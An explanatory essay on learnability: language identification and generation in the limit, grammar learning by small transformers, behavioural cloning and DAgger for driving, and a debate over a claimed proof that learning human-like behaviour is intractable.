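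A learner who hears random samples still needs some knowledge of how frequent the strings are. If speakers of L∞ might use strings longer than aaa only once in a billion sentences, a hundred short ones are almost no evidence about whether longer ones are allowed. Angluin proved in 1988 that lists of languages that cannot be learned in Gold's model also cannot be learned from random samples from an arbitrary distribution. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) strengthened her result in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, showing that for any such list and any learner, there is a case in which the learner guesses wrong infinitely often with a probability of at least one third. However, Kapur and Bilardi (1992) found in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* that knowing a minimum frequency for each string in each language can be enough. Likewise, a child who has never heard "Who do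 you wanna laugh?" can treat its absence as evidence only if she would have expected to hear it by now.

### Speaking a language without identifying it

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) keeps Gold's adversarial presenter but changes the task. After each string, the learner must produce a string of its own instead of naming a language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every string it produces belongs to the target language and has not already appeared in the presentation. All the candidate languages must be infinite, since otherwise the learner could run out of new strings. The paper proves that one algorithm succeeds for every countable list of candidates (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on), including lists for which identification is impossible.

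One of their examples uses whole numbers in place of strings. Each candidate is a sequence with equal steps, such as 5, 8, 11 and so on, and it either runs upwards from a starting point or extends in both directions. A presenter who keeps revealing lower numbers can prevent the learner from ever settling on whether the sequence has a start. But once the learner has seen 5 and 8, it can safely answer 11, 14, 17 and so on, because every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains those numbers.

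Not every list offers such safe answers. If each candidate may also include a finite set of stray numbers, everything seen so far could be stray. The general algorithm therefore has to take risks that eventually stop mattering. At step t it does the following:

1. It takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a string already heard.
2. It marks a remaining language as *critical* if it lies entirely inside every remaining language that comes before it on the list.
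3. It outputs a new string from the last critical language.

Suppose the target is number 40 on the list. Each of the 39 earlier languages either contains the whole target or lacks some string in it. Once the presenter has revealed a missing string for each language that lacks one, the only earlier languages left contain the whole target, so the target is critical from then on. Critical languages are nested, each inside the ones before it. From step 40, or from when the target becomes critical if that is later, the last critical language is therefore either the target or a part of it, so any new string from it is valid. The learner never has to identify the target. In this form, the algorithm has to determine whether one infinite language lies inside another. A refined version only checks whether particular strings belong to particular candidates, and compares longer and longer finite portions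 of the languages.

Choosing the first language on the list that fits the sentences heard does not work. If a larger language that contains the target comes before it on the list, the learner will stay with the larger language forever and may keep producing invalid strings.

### Valid output or full coverage

The algorithm can end up using only a small part of the target language, because it keeps switching to smaller languages. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that outputs only "I am a language model" and so never outputs anything false. They proved that, for any list of languages on which identification is impossible, a learner cannot eventually produce all the unseen strings of the target and nothing else. The theorem covers every generator for which one can compute whether a given string is a possible output, including models that write text one piece at a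 time.

This is because a learner could find out which strings are not in the target by checking whether a generator with full coverage can produce them. Examples from both inside and outside the target would let the learner identify it, which contradicts the assumption that the learner cannot do so. By the same reasoning, if the learner is given negative examples, valid output and full coverage are compatible for every countable list. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback on a language model's bad answers after its main training could provide such examples.

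A learner may still be able to cover much of the target. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025) points out that a learner should not expect to cover more than half, even when the target is known, because the presenter and the learner compete for unused strings. Kleinberg and Wei report in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) that one generator can always cover half if the strings are ranked, for instance by frequency, and coverage is measured as the share of the top n strings generated as n grows.

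But such an average can hide large gaps. Kleinberg and Wei also measure coverage within every sufficiently large local region, such as a topic or style. For some lists, the guaranteed local coverage is zero. If strings vary along two or more dimensions, the generator with the best guarantee for one possible target may have to do worse on another, so its designer must decide which targets matter more.

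*Representative Language Generation* (2025) requires only that the output represent groups of strings in proportion to the data, and proves that this is possible for any countable list of languages and countable set of groups under a minor extra assumption. Another option is to allow some invalid output. In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026), the learner must cover strings promptly, which in many cases makes broad coverage impossible without errors but possible with rare ones. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) shows that the trade-off between coverage and error rate depends on the collection of languages. For every level of coverage and rate of error, some collection allows that combination but nothing stricter.

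### What language models show

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that language models refute Chomsky's view, because they learn grammar without much built-in structure. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) replies that the models are trained on trillions of sentences, far more than any child hears. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) says that the models learn language because their input is rich, while people manage to learn it from poor input.

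A fairer test would give a model about as much language as a child gets. Estimates for the first five years range from about 6 to 60 million words. Yang and colleagues trained small transformers on 10 to 50 million words, mostly transcribed speech, after removing the sentences that directly show the right rule. They then gave the models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked which of the two each model found more probable. The pairs covered four constructions:

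- *Yes/no questions*, as in Chomsky's example.
- *Islands*, which are clauses that a question word cannot move out of. "What did Ruth who helped the girl like?" is grammatical, but "What did Ruth who helped like the girl?" is not.
- *Reflexives*, as in "The boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong.
- *Wanna*, as described above.

For comparison, they trained a model that predicts each word from only the four words before it, and tested GPT-2, an older language model trained on 40 gigabytes of text. The table shows how often each model rated the grammatical sentence higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

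| Construction | Transformer, 10m words | Transformer, 50m words | Four-word window, 50m words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 53.8% | 56.9% | 78.7% |
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| Reflexives | 52.8% | 65.1% | 43.1% | 77.5% |
| Wanna | 77.7% | 84.9% | 74.6% | 43.6% |

The transformers scored above chance on all four, which is evidence that a learner without built-in grammar can pick up some of these patterns indirectly. The evidence is strongest for islands and reflexives, where the transformer clearly beat the four-word window. On Chomsky's example, the window model did slightly better even though it cannot represent which clause is the main one, so a score in the mid-fifties is little evidence of whether the transformer learned the structural rule. Doubling the data to 100 million words and leaving the direct examples in did not help with questions.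 GPT-2 probably scored low on "wanna" because the word is rare in written text.

Far more data does help, and GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type of sentence in the test. But that does not explain how a four-year-old manages with far less. Yang and colleagues also built three biases into their models, including one towards syntactic trees and one that imitates a child's short working memory. These improved the models' grammar in general, but did not consistently help with the four constructions. The researchers conclude that innate syntax is not the only possible route to such rules, and that children's efficiency must come from biases other than those they tried. They caution that children and models took different tests, so the scores are not directly comparable.

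### Equal fit, different behaviour

Even an unlimited amount of text would leave some of a model's behaviour undetermined. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained transformers on an artificial language with two rules: each string has equal numbers of a's and b's, and all the a's come before the b's. The researchers then asked the models to continue strings such as abaa, which already break the second rule. Such strings never occur in the language, so the training data contain no information about how to continue them. A model could still follow the first rule by adding two b's to abaa.

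On average, the models restored the balance in 43.7% of cases, compared with none before training. The researchers also trained one model with extra examples of balanced continuations and another with extra examples of bad ones. All three kinds of model fitted the original language equally well but differed widely in how often they restored the balance. Fit to the data therefore cannot explain the 43.7%, which must come from the inductive bias of the transformers and their training.

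If every string had at least a small chance of occurring, an exact fit to infinite data would determine the whole model. But real models fit only approximately, and Reizinger and colleagues show that models can then still differ in important ways. They start from an idealised model that can learn a new task from examples in its prompt, and construct another that lacks this ability on certain long prompts. Such prompts are so rare that the two models' fit can be as close as one likes. Two models can therefore score almost the same at predicting ordinary text but respond very differently to an unusual request.

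### From sentences to other behaviour

Most records of behaviour, like the speech a child hears, show what people did and rarely what they would refuse to do. If the commuter's log contains no rides after midnight, she may dislike riding at night, or she may never have had a reason to go out. As with Horning's learner, an analyst can learn from the gap only by knowing how often the occasion should have come up. Researchers can sometimes ask people directly. A linguist who asks a speaker whether a sentence sounds right gets the negative examples that Gold's learner lacks. Such judgements are close to the behaviour of interest in grammar, but what people say they would do in a flood is weaker evidence of what they will do.

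The success of generation applies more to imitation than to forecasting. A program could produce plausible mornings for the commuter forever without identifying her rule, and it could avoid snow entirely, whereas a forecaster can't choose the situation. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their theorem to prompts that the learner has to complete, but they count any valid continuation as a success. Someone forecasting the commuter's choice on a snowy morning has to predict the one thing she will actually do, and both cycling and taking the bus are plausible.

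Other behaviour also lacks some features that make language easier to model. All these theorems assume that the target language is on the learner's list of candidates and doesn't change, and that each string is either in the language or not. If the commuter cycles on 70% of dry mornings, one bus ride on a dry morning doesn't eliminate a rule that allows exceptions, and she may change her habits while the analyst is still collecting data.

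A child also has the advantage of learning from people who were once children themselves and had to generalise from their own limited samples, probably with much the same biases as hers. If her guess about a sentence she has never heard matches theirs, it is correct, because their usage determines what counts as English. A machine that predicts human behaviour has this advantage only to the extent that it generalises the way people do.

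## Teaching a car to drive by copying a human driver

When a program steers a car by predicting what a human driver would do, each prediction moves the car and so changes the next camera image. After a mistake, the car may be in a situation that the human driver never entered. By contrast, neither the commuter's choice between cycling and taking the bus nor an analyst's prediction of it affects the next day's weather.

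Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem with ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), a small neural network that steered a modified Chevy van. He trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the turn that would bring the van back to the centre of the road (Pomerleau, 1989, *ALVINN*). It then followed a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre per second. He hoped to train it on a human's driving next, but warned that besides examples of accurate driving, the network would also need examples of returning to the centre after a mistake.

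Pomerleau (1990), in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, reported a neural network that learned to drive in under five minutes by watching a human driver. The network predicted the person's steering direction (the behaviour) from the camera image (the situation). Researchers now call this method *behavioural cloning*. It treats a record of someone's actions as an ordinary dataset and fits a rule that predicts the behaviour from the situation.

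A person who keeps to the middle of the road never shows the network what to do near the edge. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau filled this gap with software that shifted each camera image sideways, seven times to the left and seven times to the right in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction to match. Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, including on stretches of road they had not been trained on. Pomerleau could add these 14 examples per image without the driver demonstrating them because he already knew how a van that was off centre should steer.

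### How a small error rate can ruin a trip

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad the problem can get without such a fix. Suppose a trip has T steps, and each step costs 0 if it goes well and at most 1 if it goes badly. Let e be the program's average error rate per step in the situations that the human driver meets. The extra cost of letting the program drive is then at most eT², for the following reasons:

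1. Until its first mistake, the program is exactly where the human would be, so e describes its chance of going wrong. Adding up that chance over T steps, the probability of any mistake during the trip is at most eT.
2. After the first mistake, the car may be in situations that the record lacks, where e tells us nothing. At worst, every remaining step goes badly, which costs at most T.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most eT × T, or eT².

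If e = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the drive lasts just over three minutes at five steering decisions a second. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, we would expect one bad step. The bound allows 1,000, which is every step of the trip, so it guarantees nothing. It is somewhat loose, because a mistake halfway through can spoil only 500 steps. If the program has a 0.1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, the expected number of bad steps is about 368. On a trip of 100 steps it is about 5, so making the trip ten times as long multiplies the expected number of bad steps by about 75.

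*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example of the same problem outside driving, in which a learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training it predicts from the correct previous item, but in use it predicts from its own last prediction. With the same e and T, the paper's formula gives about 284 expected mistakes. A later section covers the same difference in cognitive models such as Centaur, which use a person's real past choices to predict the next one but their own past predictions to simulate a whole session.

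How much this matters depends on how much a learner's output affects its next situation. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, with only a small part of its input coming from its own last guess. Training on correct previous letters gave 83.6% accuracy, and training on the program's own guesses raised this to only 85.5%.

### Asking the driver about the program's own mistakes

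Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. A human drives, and the learner fits a rule to the record.
2. The rule drives the car. The human watches and indicates how they would steer at each moment, but this has no effect on the car.
3. The program adds the new situations to the record, paired with the human's answers.
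4. The learner fits a new rule to the whole record, and the process repeats from step 2.

If the car drifts towards the edge of the road, the record now includes what the human would do there. After many rounds, the designer keeps the rule that performed best in separate trials.

The cost of DAgger's best rule exceeds that of the human's driving by at most about ueT plus a constant. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the trip if the human takes over straight afterwards. The bound comes from comparing trips in which the program drives the first part and the human drives the rest. Letting the program drive one step longer adds to the cost only if it makes a mistake at that step, and then it adds at most u. Going from an all-human trip to an all-program trip takes T such changes, and each adds at most u times the error rate e on average, which makes ueT in total.

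With e = 0.001, T = 1,000 and u = 1, the bound is one bad step plus the constant. If the human needs ten steps to recover from a mistake, u is 10 and the bound is ten bad steps plus the constant. If a single mistake can send the car over a cliff, u is about 1,000 and the bound is no better than for behavioural cloning.

The bound also requires the learner to have the *no-regret* property, meaning that over many rounds its average error approaches that of the best single rule in hindsight. The number of rounds must be roughly proportional to uT. The symbol e now means the error rate of the best available rule on all the situations the program reached in training, including those its mistakes led to, which may be harder than ordinary driving. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes two possible outcomes: either the learning problem becomes too hard for any rule in the class,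 or some round produces a rule with only about eT errors.

In a test with the racing game Super Tux Kart, DAgger did much better than the theory guarantees. The learner steered from a tiny version of the screen image, and the kart could fall off the track, which floated in space. According to Bagnell, simple copying led to three or four failures per lap, and adding more human driving never brought this close to zero. Overfitting was not the cause, because the learner's errors on unseen frames of human driving were close to its training errors. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each one lap long, Ross and colleagues had a steering rule that never let the kart fall off. But the game limited the consequences of any one mistake by putting a fallen kart back in the middle of the track, which does not happen with a real car.

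DAgger also cannot make up for information the rule never receives. Bagnell describes a controller that learned from a human pilot to fly between trees in a forest and became nearly as good as the pilot. The controller sometimes dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then crashed into it sideways while avoiding another. It had no memory of earlier images, so more corrections from the pilot were unlikely to help much.

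### When trip length matters less, and when it matters more

Behavioural cloning often works well without such corrections. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the trial-and-error methods in the same comparisons could not. Part of the explanation may be that the eT² bound takes the error rate per step as given, although longer trips also provide more data.

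Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarise a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra about a learner that chooses the rule under which the recorded trips are most probable. Suppose the learner chooses among m rules, including the driver's own, and the driver always does the same thing in the same situation. After n recorded trips, the chance that the program's trip departs from the driver's at any point is at most about ln(m)/n, whatever the length of the trip. With a million rules and 10,000 trips, this bound is about 0.14%, up to a constant factor. The expected loss can still be larger on a longer trip, but as a share of the trip it does not grow with the trip's length.

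This does not contradict the older bound. A 0.14% chance of a mistake over 1,000 steps means an error rate of about one in 700,000 per step, far below the 0.001 in the example above. The result does depend on its assumptions:

- If the driver sometimes acts differently in the same situation, the bound becomes the square root of ln(m)/n, or about 3.7% in this example.
- If the driver may follow a different rule at every step, ln(m) itself grows with T, and the quadratic growth can return.
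- The program must be able to match the driver's action exactly, which is possible for choosing a word or a chess move but not for a steering angle.

Without exact matches, the program is always slightly off, and these small deviations may shrink or grow. If a deviation grows by 1% at every step, one millimetre becomes about 21 metres after 1,000 steps. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can occur even in a system that would damp out disturbances if left alone. They describe two possible systems, each with its own expert, that the demonstrations do not distinguish well enough. Corrections that steady one system make the other unstable. Doing nothing would keep both systems stable but would not copy either expert.

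Their theorem for stable systems covers programs whose actions vary smoothly with the current situation and have either no randomness or the same amount in every situation. The theorem need not hold for other kinds of program. If the system may be unstable, as when balancing a pole, no method that learns only from such demonstrations can always avoid exponential growth in its errors. They also show that simple copying works if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out around the expert's usual path.

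Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that two common practices in robotics can prevent the growth:

- *Action chunking* means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out without looking again. If the system damps errors by itself, this gives it time to do so before the program reacts to its own mistakes.
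- *Noise injection* means disturbing the expert's actions at random during the demonstrations, so that the record includes recoveries. It can work even in systems that do not damp errors by themselves, as long as the expert can steady them. In theory, the learner then does not need repeated rounds of correction as in DAgger.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a bound that allows error to double at every step, so 20 steps would multiply it a millionfold. The paper also reports that a program that looks only at older observations reduces this growth as much as chunking does. This suggests that part of chunking's benefit comes from not reacting to the program's own latest errors.

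It is less clear how often errors shrink by themselves in real tasks. Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, added small errors to robots' actions in 12 simulated tasks and measured whether the errors grew or shrank. In most situations the trend was too small or too uncertain to classify. In the rest, errors grew more often than they shrank, and giving the program new observations rarely turned clear growth into clear shrinkage. These tasks involved robot arms, so the proportions may differ for cars.

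Cao and Xie study another approach, in which programs sort continuous actions into bins, much as the first ALVINN chose among 45 steering directions. They prove that the resulting error grows only polynomially with T if the system is stable and the rule changes smoothly with the situation.

### The brake light

A program can also copy a driver's behaviour accurately while relying on the wrong cause. Suppose its camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as the common cause of the braking and the light. Once braking begins, it usually continues for several steps, so the light predicts the driver's next action very well.

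Suppose a recorded drive of 1,000 steps includes five periods of braking, each lasting 20 steps, and a light shows whether the driver was braking at the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first step of each braking period and the first step after it, which makes ten errors, or 1% of steps. The error rate would be about the same on unseen recordings of the same driver. But a program that follows this rule will never brake when it drives, because the light is off at the start and only braking turns it on.

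de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this *causal misidentification* and found it in several standard control tasks and in realistic driving settings. More information can make performance worse, since a program that could not see the dashboard would have to learn from the road. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts a rule that watches the light with one that watches for a pedestrian. Both work in the recorded conditions, but only the second one works when the light is missing.

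Hiding the dashboard would remove this shortcut, but there are others. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several known cases. A program that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped. One that receives earlier observations may learn to repeat its previous action. Some general-purpose robot models base their actions on the camera's viewpoint and ignore their instructions. These inputs can't always be left out, because a driver needs to know the car's speed.

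De Haan and colleagues propose that the program intervene, either by driving with different assumptions about which inputs matter and observing the results, or by asking the expert about selected situations. DAgger can help for the same reason. When the car approaches a pedestrian with the light off, the human says to brake, which contradicts the rule about the light. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* says that such questioning is general but resource-intensive, and that none of the less demanding fixes has been shown to work beyond the case it was designed for. Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis, and some attribute these failures to covariate shift caused by the program's own actions. The two explanations are compatible, since the shift exposes the wrong rule.

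### Situations that drivers rarely meet

Some situations, such as drifting towards the kerb, are rare in the record because good drivers avoid them. A program may get into them often, and shifted images, noise injection and DAgger can all supply examples. Other situations, such as a sofa lying in the fast lane, are rare for every driver. Shifting an ordinary image sideways does not add a sofa to it, and DAgger will include one only if the car happens to meet it in training. Even a large sample can easily miss something that rare, as with the flooded bridge.

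A simulator can produce scenes with a sofa in the road, but the program then learns about the simulator's world. When the roads in Pomerleau's artificial images were less curved than the test road, ALVINN had trouble at sharp bends. The images also took about six hours of computing to generate. The program must also be given the correct behaviour for each simulated scene. For lane keeping, Pomerleau could calculate the correct turn from the shape of the road, but no such formula gives what a human driver would do about a sofa, so someone has to drive the simulated car or make up a rule.

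Human correction on the road has practical problems too. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that repeatedly switching control between the program and the expert can make the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert takes over whenever the machine enters an unsafe state and returns control once it is safe again. More recent methods let the expert push against the machine and feel its resistance, so that corrections don't interrupt the program. All of these methods depend on a person noticing the danger in time.

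### Asking only when unsure

The program can instead decide when to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, analyse a learner that starts with no prior knowledge and acts in a world that never resets, even for training. The learner is designed to underestimate the probability that the demonstrator would take each action. Its estimates therefore add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that it asks the demonstrator what to do.

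Suppose two models of a driver both fit the record of their past driving. When a branch is lying in the road, one model gives the driver a 90% chance of braking and a 10% chance of swerving, while the other gives 60% and 40%. A cautious learner could use the lower figure for each action. It would then brake with probability 60%, swerve with probability 10% and ask the driver what to do with probability 30%. If either model is correct, the learner is never more likely to choose an action by itself than the driver would be to choose it. Including the times the learner asks and follows the driver's answer, each action is at most 1.3 times as likely as it would be with the driver in control. The learner doesn't need to ask when the two models agree.

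Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control throughout, its probability with the learner in control also has an upper limit. The event could be a crash, and nobody has to define a crash for the learner or give it examples. This guarantee is stronger than a low average error rate because it covers whatever situations the learner's actions lead to. It does not make the learner safer than the demonstrator, and like other Bayesian guarantees, it holds only if the demonstrator's way of acting is among the candidates the learner considers.

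The paper also proves that the learner's questions rapidly become less frequent. This does not fix the number of questions or ensure that they come at convenient times. If the learner had only the commuter's two rules to choose from, it could copy her on every dry or rainy morning without asking, but would ask on the first snowy one. She could answer over breakfast, whereas a driver approaching a sofa at full speed might have less than a second to answer.

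## The claimed proof that human-like behaviour is too hard to learn

The methods for copying a driver all depend on getting the right demonstrations and corrections. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no data would be good enough for learning human behaviour in general. They argue that any method that learns to behave even slightly like people would need an astronomical amount of time or data. They accept that the mind works by computation, unlike Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whose impossibility argument is in the next section.

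### Dr Ingenia's task

The proof concerns a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can sample freely from the distribution of human situations and behaviours. The samples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

Each situation is a string of n bits. If the commuter's phone recorded 20 yes/no facts about each morning, n would be 20 and there would be about a million possible situations. Behaviours are also strings of bits, and in each situation some of them count as human-like, meaning that people might show them there. *AI-by-Learning* is the task of finding a program, no longer than some limit K, for which

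P(the program's behaviour is human-like) ≥ chance + ε

Here "chance" is the share of all possible behaviours that are human-like in the situation. The method may fail most of the time, as long as it finds such a program with probability at least δ. Both ε and δ must be *non-negligible*, meaning they shrink no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Suppose n is 10,000, there are two possible behaviours of which one is human-like, and ε and δ are both 1/n. A method then passes if one attempt in 10,000 yields a program that is right 50.01% of the time. van Rooij and colleagues chose such a weak requirement because if meeting it is intractable, so is meeting any stricter one.

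A problem is *tractable* if some algorithm solves every case of it in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. For n = 100, n² is 10,000, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

### The proof

The proof relies on a second problem, *Perfect-vs-Chance*. The solver can draw samples that each consist of an n-bit string x and a single bit y. It also receives a number k and a promise that one of two things is true:

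- Some efficient program of at most k bits always predicts y correctly from x.
- No program of at most k bits, however slow, predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. For n = 10,000, its advantage might be at most 10⁻³⁰.

The solver has to work out which of the two possibilities holds. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) proved that this is intractable under a standard assumption discussed below, even though the two possibilities are so far apart.

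van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could also solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly:

1. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat x as the situation and y as the behaviour, and set K to k.
2. Run the learning method many times. If each run succeeds with probability 1/10,000, then 30,000 runs give a 95% chance of at least one success.
3. Test every resulting program on fresh samples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about three billion samples per program are enough to tell 50.01% from 50% reliably for all 30,000.
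4. If the best program beats chance by the required margin, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

The method must eventually find a program that beats chance if a perfect program exists, and has none to find otherwise. The numbers of runs and tests are large but grow only polynomially with n, so the procedure is tractable if the learning method is. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, AI-by-Learning must be intractable too. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the *Ingenia Theorem*.

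They conclude that human-level AI cannot be inevitable, because no one can claim that a search is bound to succeed in practice without a tractable way of searching. They also conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in "exponentially many situations" however impressive it looks. They consider tests that suggest otherwise not rigorous enough. Modelling language, reasoning and perception separately would not help either, since a tractable way of building the parts and combining them would be a tractable way of building the whole.

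### The swapped distribution

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the flaw in the proof's first step. Ingenia's method has to work on samples of human behaviour, but the proof runs it on samples from an arbitrary case of Perfect-vs-Chance, which need not resemble human behaviour. A method could work on human behaviour and still fail on these samples. The paper containing the proof uses the same letter, D, for both distributions, which makes the switch easy to miss. Its appendix requires the method to learn "regardless of the distribution", as long as a computer can sample from it efficiently.

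With that requirement the proof works, but it is then about learning arbitrary rules from examples, and the new claim about human behaviour remains unproved. Computer scientists have long accepted that some rules are quick to follow but infeasible to learn.

Guerzhoy illustrates this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If we replace "human behaviour" with "ImageNet labels" throughout the proof, the mathematics stays the same, so it would also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable. Neural networks have been doing this well since 2012. Guerzhoy also gives a simpler example, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The proof would imply that this is intractable too, although a program need only average the pixels, which works for images of any size. This example avoids an objection one could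 raise to the first, that neural networks succeed on ImageNet only at a limited size or on lenient tests, much as van Rooij and colleagues explain the apparent successes of AI in general.

He also compares the argument to a mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can each be made true or false so that a given list of conditions is satisfied. SAT is intractable in general, under the usual assumption, but a computer can solve it quickly if each condition involves at most two variables. Intractability concerns the worst cases, so a particular case isn't necessarily hard just because it is a case of SAT. Likewise, the theorem shows that every efficient method fails on *some* distribution, but it gives no reason to think that human behaviour is such a distribution.

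In the hard cases of Hirahara's theorem, the perfect program, when there is one, counts how many features on a certain list are present and answers according to whether the number is odd or even. A commuter who behaved this way might check 10,000 facts about the morning and cycle if an odd number of those on a secret list were true. Hirahara notes that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, quickly finds a rule that fits. It is hard, however, to decide whether any such rule can be compressed into a sufficiently short program. An engineer with room to store the whole list, at one bit per feature, would not need to compress it. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to buy more memory, but the hardness result they use applies only when memory is tightly limited. According to Hirahara, there is a fundamental obstacle to proving the same kind of hardness for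 learners without a size limit.

The low bar makes AI-by-Learning look easy for real human behaviour. Suppose the situations are questions and the behaviours are typed replies. A program that always types "I don't know" would probably pass, because people might give that reply to almost any question, whereas nearly all random strings of the same length are gibberish. This program is useless, like the model that outputs only "I am a language model", but finding it took no learning. A stricter definition of human-like would exclude it, but the proof would still need a reason why human behaviour is hard to learn under that definition.

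### The authors' side

van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply, although Guerzhoy's critique appeared in the same journal as their paper in 2026. Two points in their defence come from the paper itself.

Van Rooij et al. argue that the ideal conditions make Ingenia's task easier than the real one, so its difficulty is a lower bound on that of building human-like AI. Guerzhoy answers that they made the task easier in some ways but may have made it harder by requiring success on every distribution. Unless someone proves that learning human behaviour is at least as hard as Ingenia's task, the result is not a lower bound.

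They also restrict the theorem to distributions that a computer can sample efficiently, which should include human behaviour if people are efficient computers. Guerzhoy replies that this condition still allows many distributions unlike human behaviour, such as ones in which people regularly produce ungrammatical strings of words.

A Radboud University article about van Rooij and Guest's work includes a different objection, to treating AI models as explanations of the mind. People made tide tables long before they understood what causes tides, and nobody thinks the tables explain tides. This is a fair point about explanation, but it is encouraging for prediction, because sailors could use the tables to predict when the water would rise.

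### Could people make themselves unpredictable?

One way to repair the proof would be to find something people do that no efficient method can learn. Candidates include computing *pseudorandom functions*, which are used in cryptography. Anyone who knows such a function's secret key can compute it quickly, but without the key its outputs look random to every efficient observer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) points out that this definition implies nobody can learn such a function in polynomial time. van Rooij and colleagues mention that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything computable, so a sufficiently patient person could compute one of these functions by hand, and no efficient method could learn that behaviour.

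Guerzhoy doubts that this repairs the theorem. Human working memory is small, so people would have to write down their intermediate steps, and if the data include these steps, learning may become much easier. If the data leave them out, the task becomes artificial, like predicting messages that a person has encrypted with a secret random key. Nobody can do that, but we learn little from it about human behaviour in general. People may also carry out only known algorithms or ones close to them, not *arbitrary* ones, and a learner whose data include the corresponding code could just run it.

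Another problem with the repair is that the unlearnable behaviour would have to make up almost everything people do. AI-by-Learning averages over all situations, so if people spend one moment in a million encrypting things by hand, a learner can fail at all of those moments and still pass easily.

### What the intractability rests on

*NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and *P* is the class of problems it can also solve in polynomial time. Most experts believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it. Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Because Hirahara's proof and learning methods both use randomness, the Ingenia Theorem needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It assumes that even randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem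 in NP quickly.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a much stronger conjecture, that the time needed to solve 3-SAT (SAT with three variables in each condition) grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Aaronson mentions in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026). Since the hypothesis was stronger than P ≠ NP, as Wikipedia's *Exponential time hypothesis* explains, P versus NP is still open. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far too slow. For example, an algorithm that takes 2^√n steps needs about 10³⁰ steps when n = 10,000.

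The Ingenia Theorem did not depend on the hypothesis, so it still holds for arbitrary distributions. But the refutation weakens the claim that the resources required would be *astronomical*. If the hypothesis had been true for randomised algorithms as well, the time needed for the worst cases of Perfect-vs-Chance would have grown at least as fast as 2^(n^c) for some constant c > 0. The remaining assumption implies only that the time grows faster than every fixed power of n. A running time of n^(log log n), with logarithms to base 2, also grows that fast, yet it is still below n⁵ when n = 1,000,000. However, the refutation doesn't provide a fast way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, because translating a case of it into 3-SAT may make it much larger.

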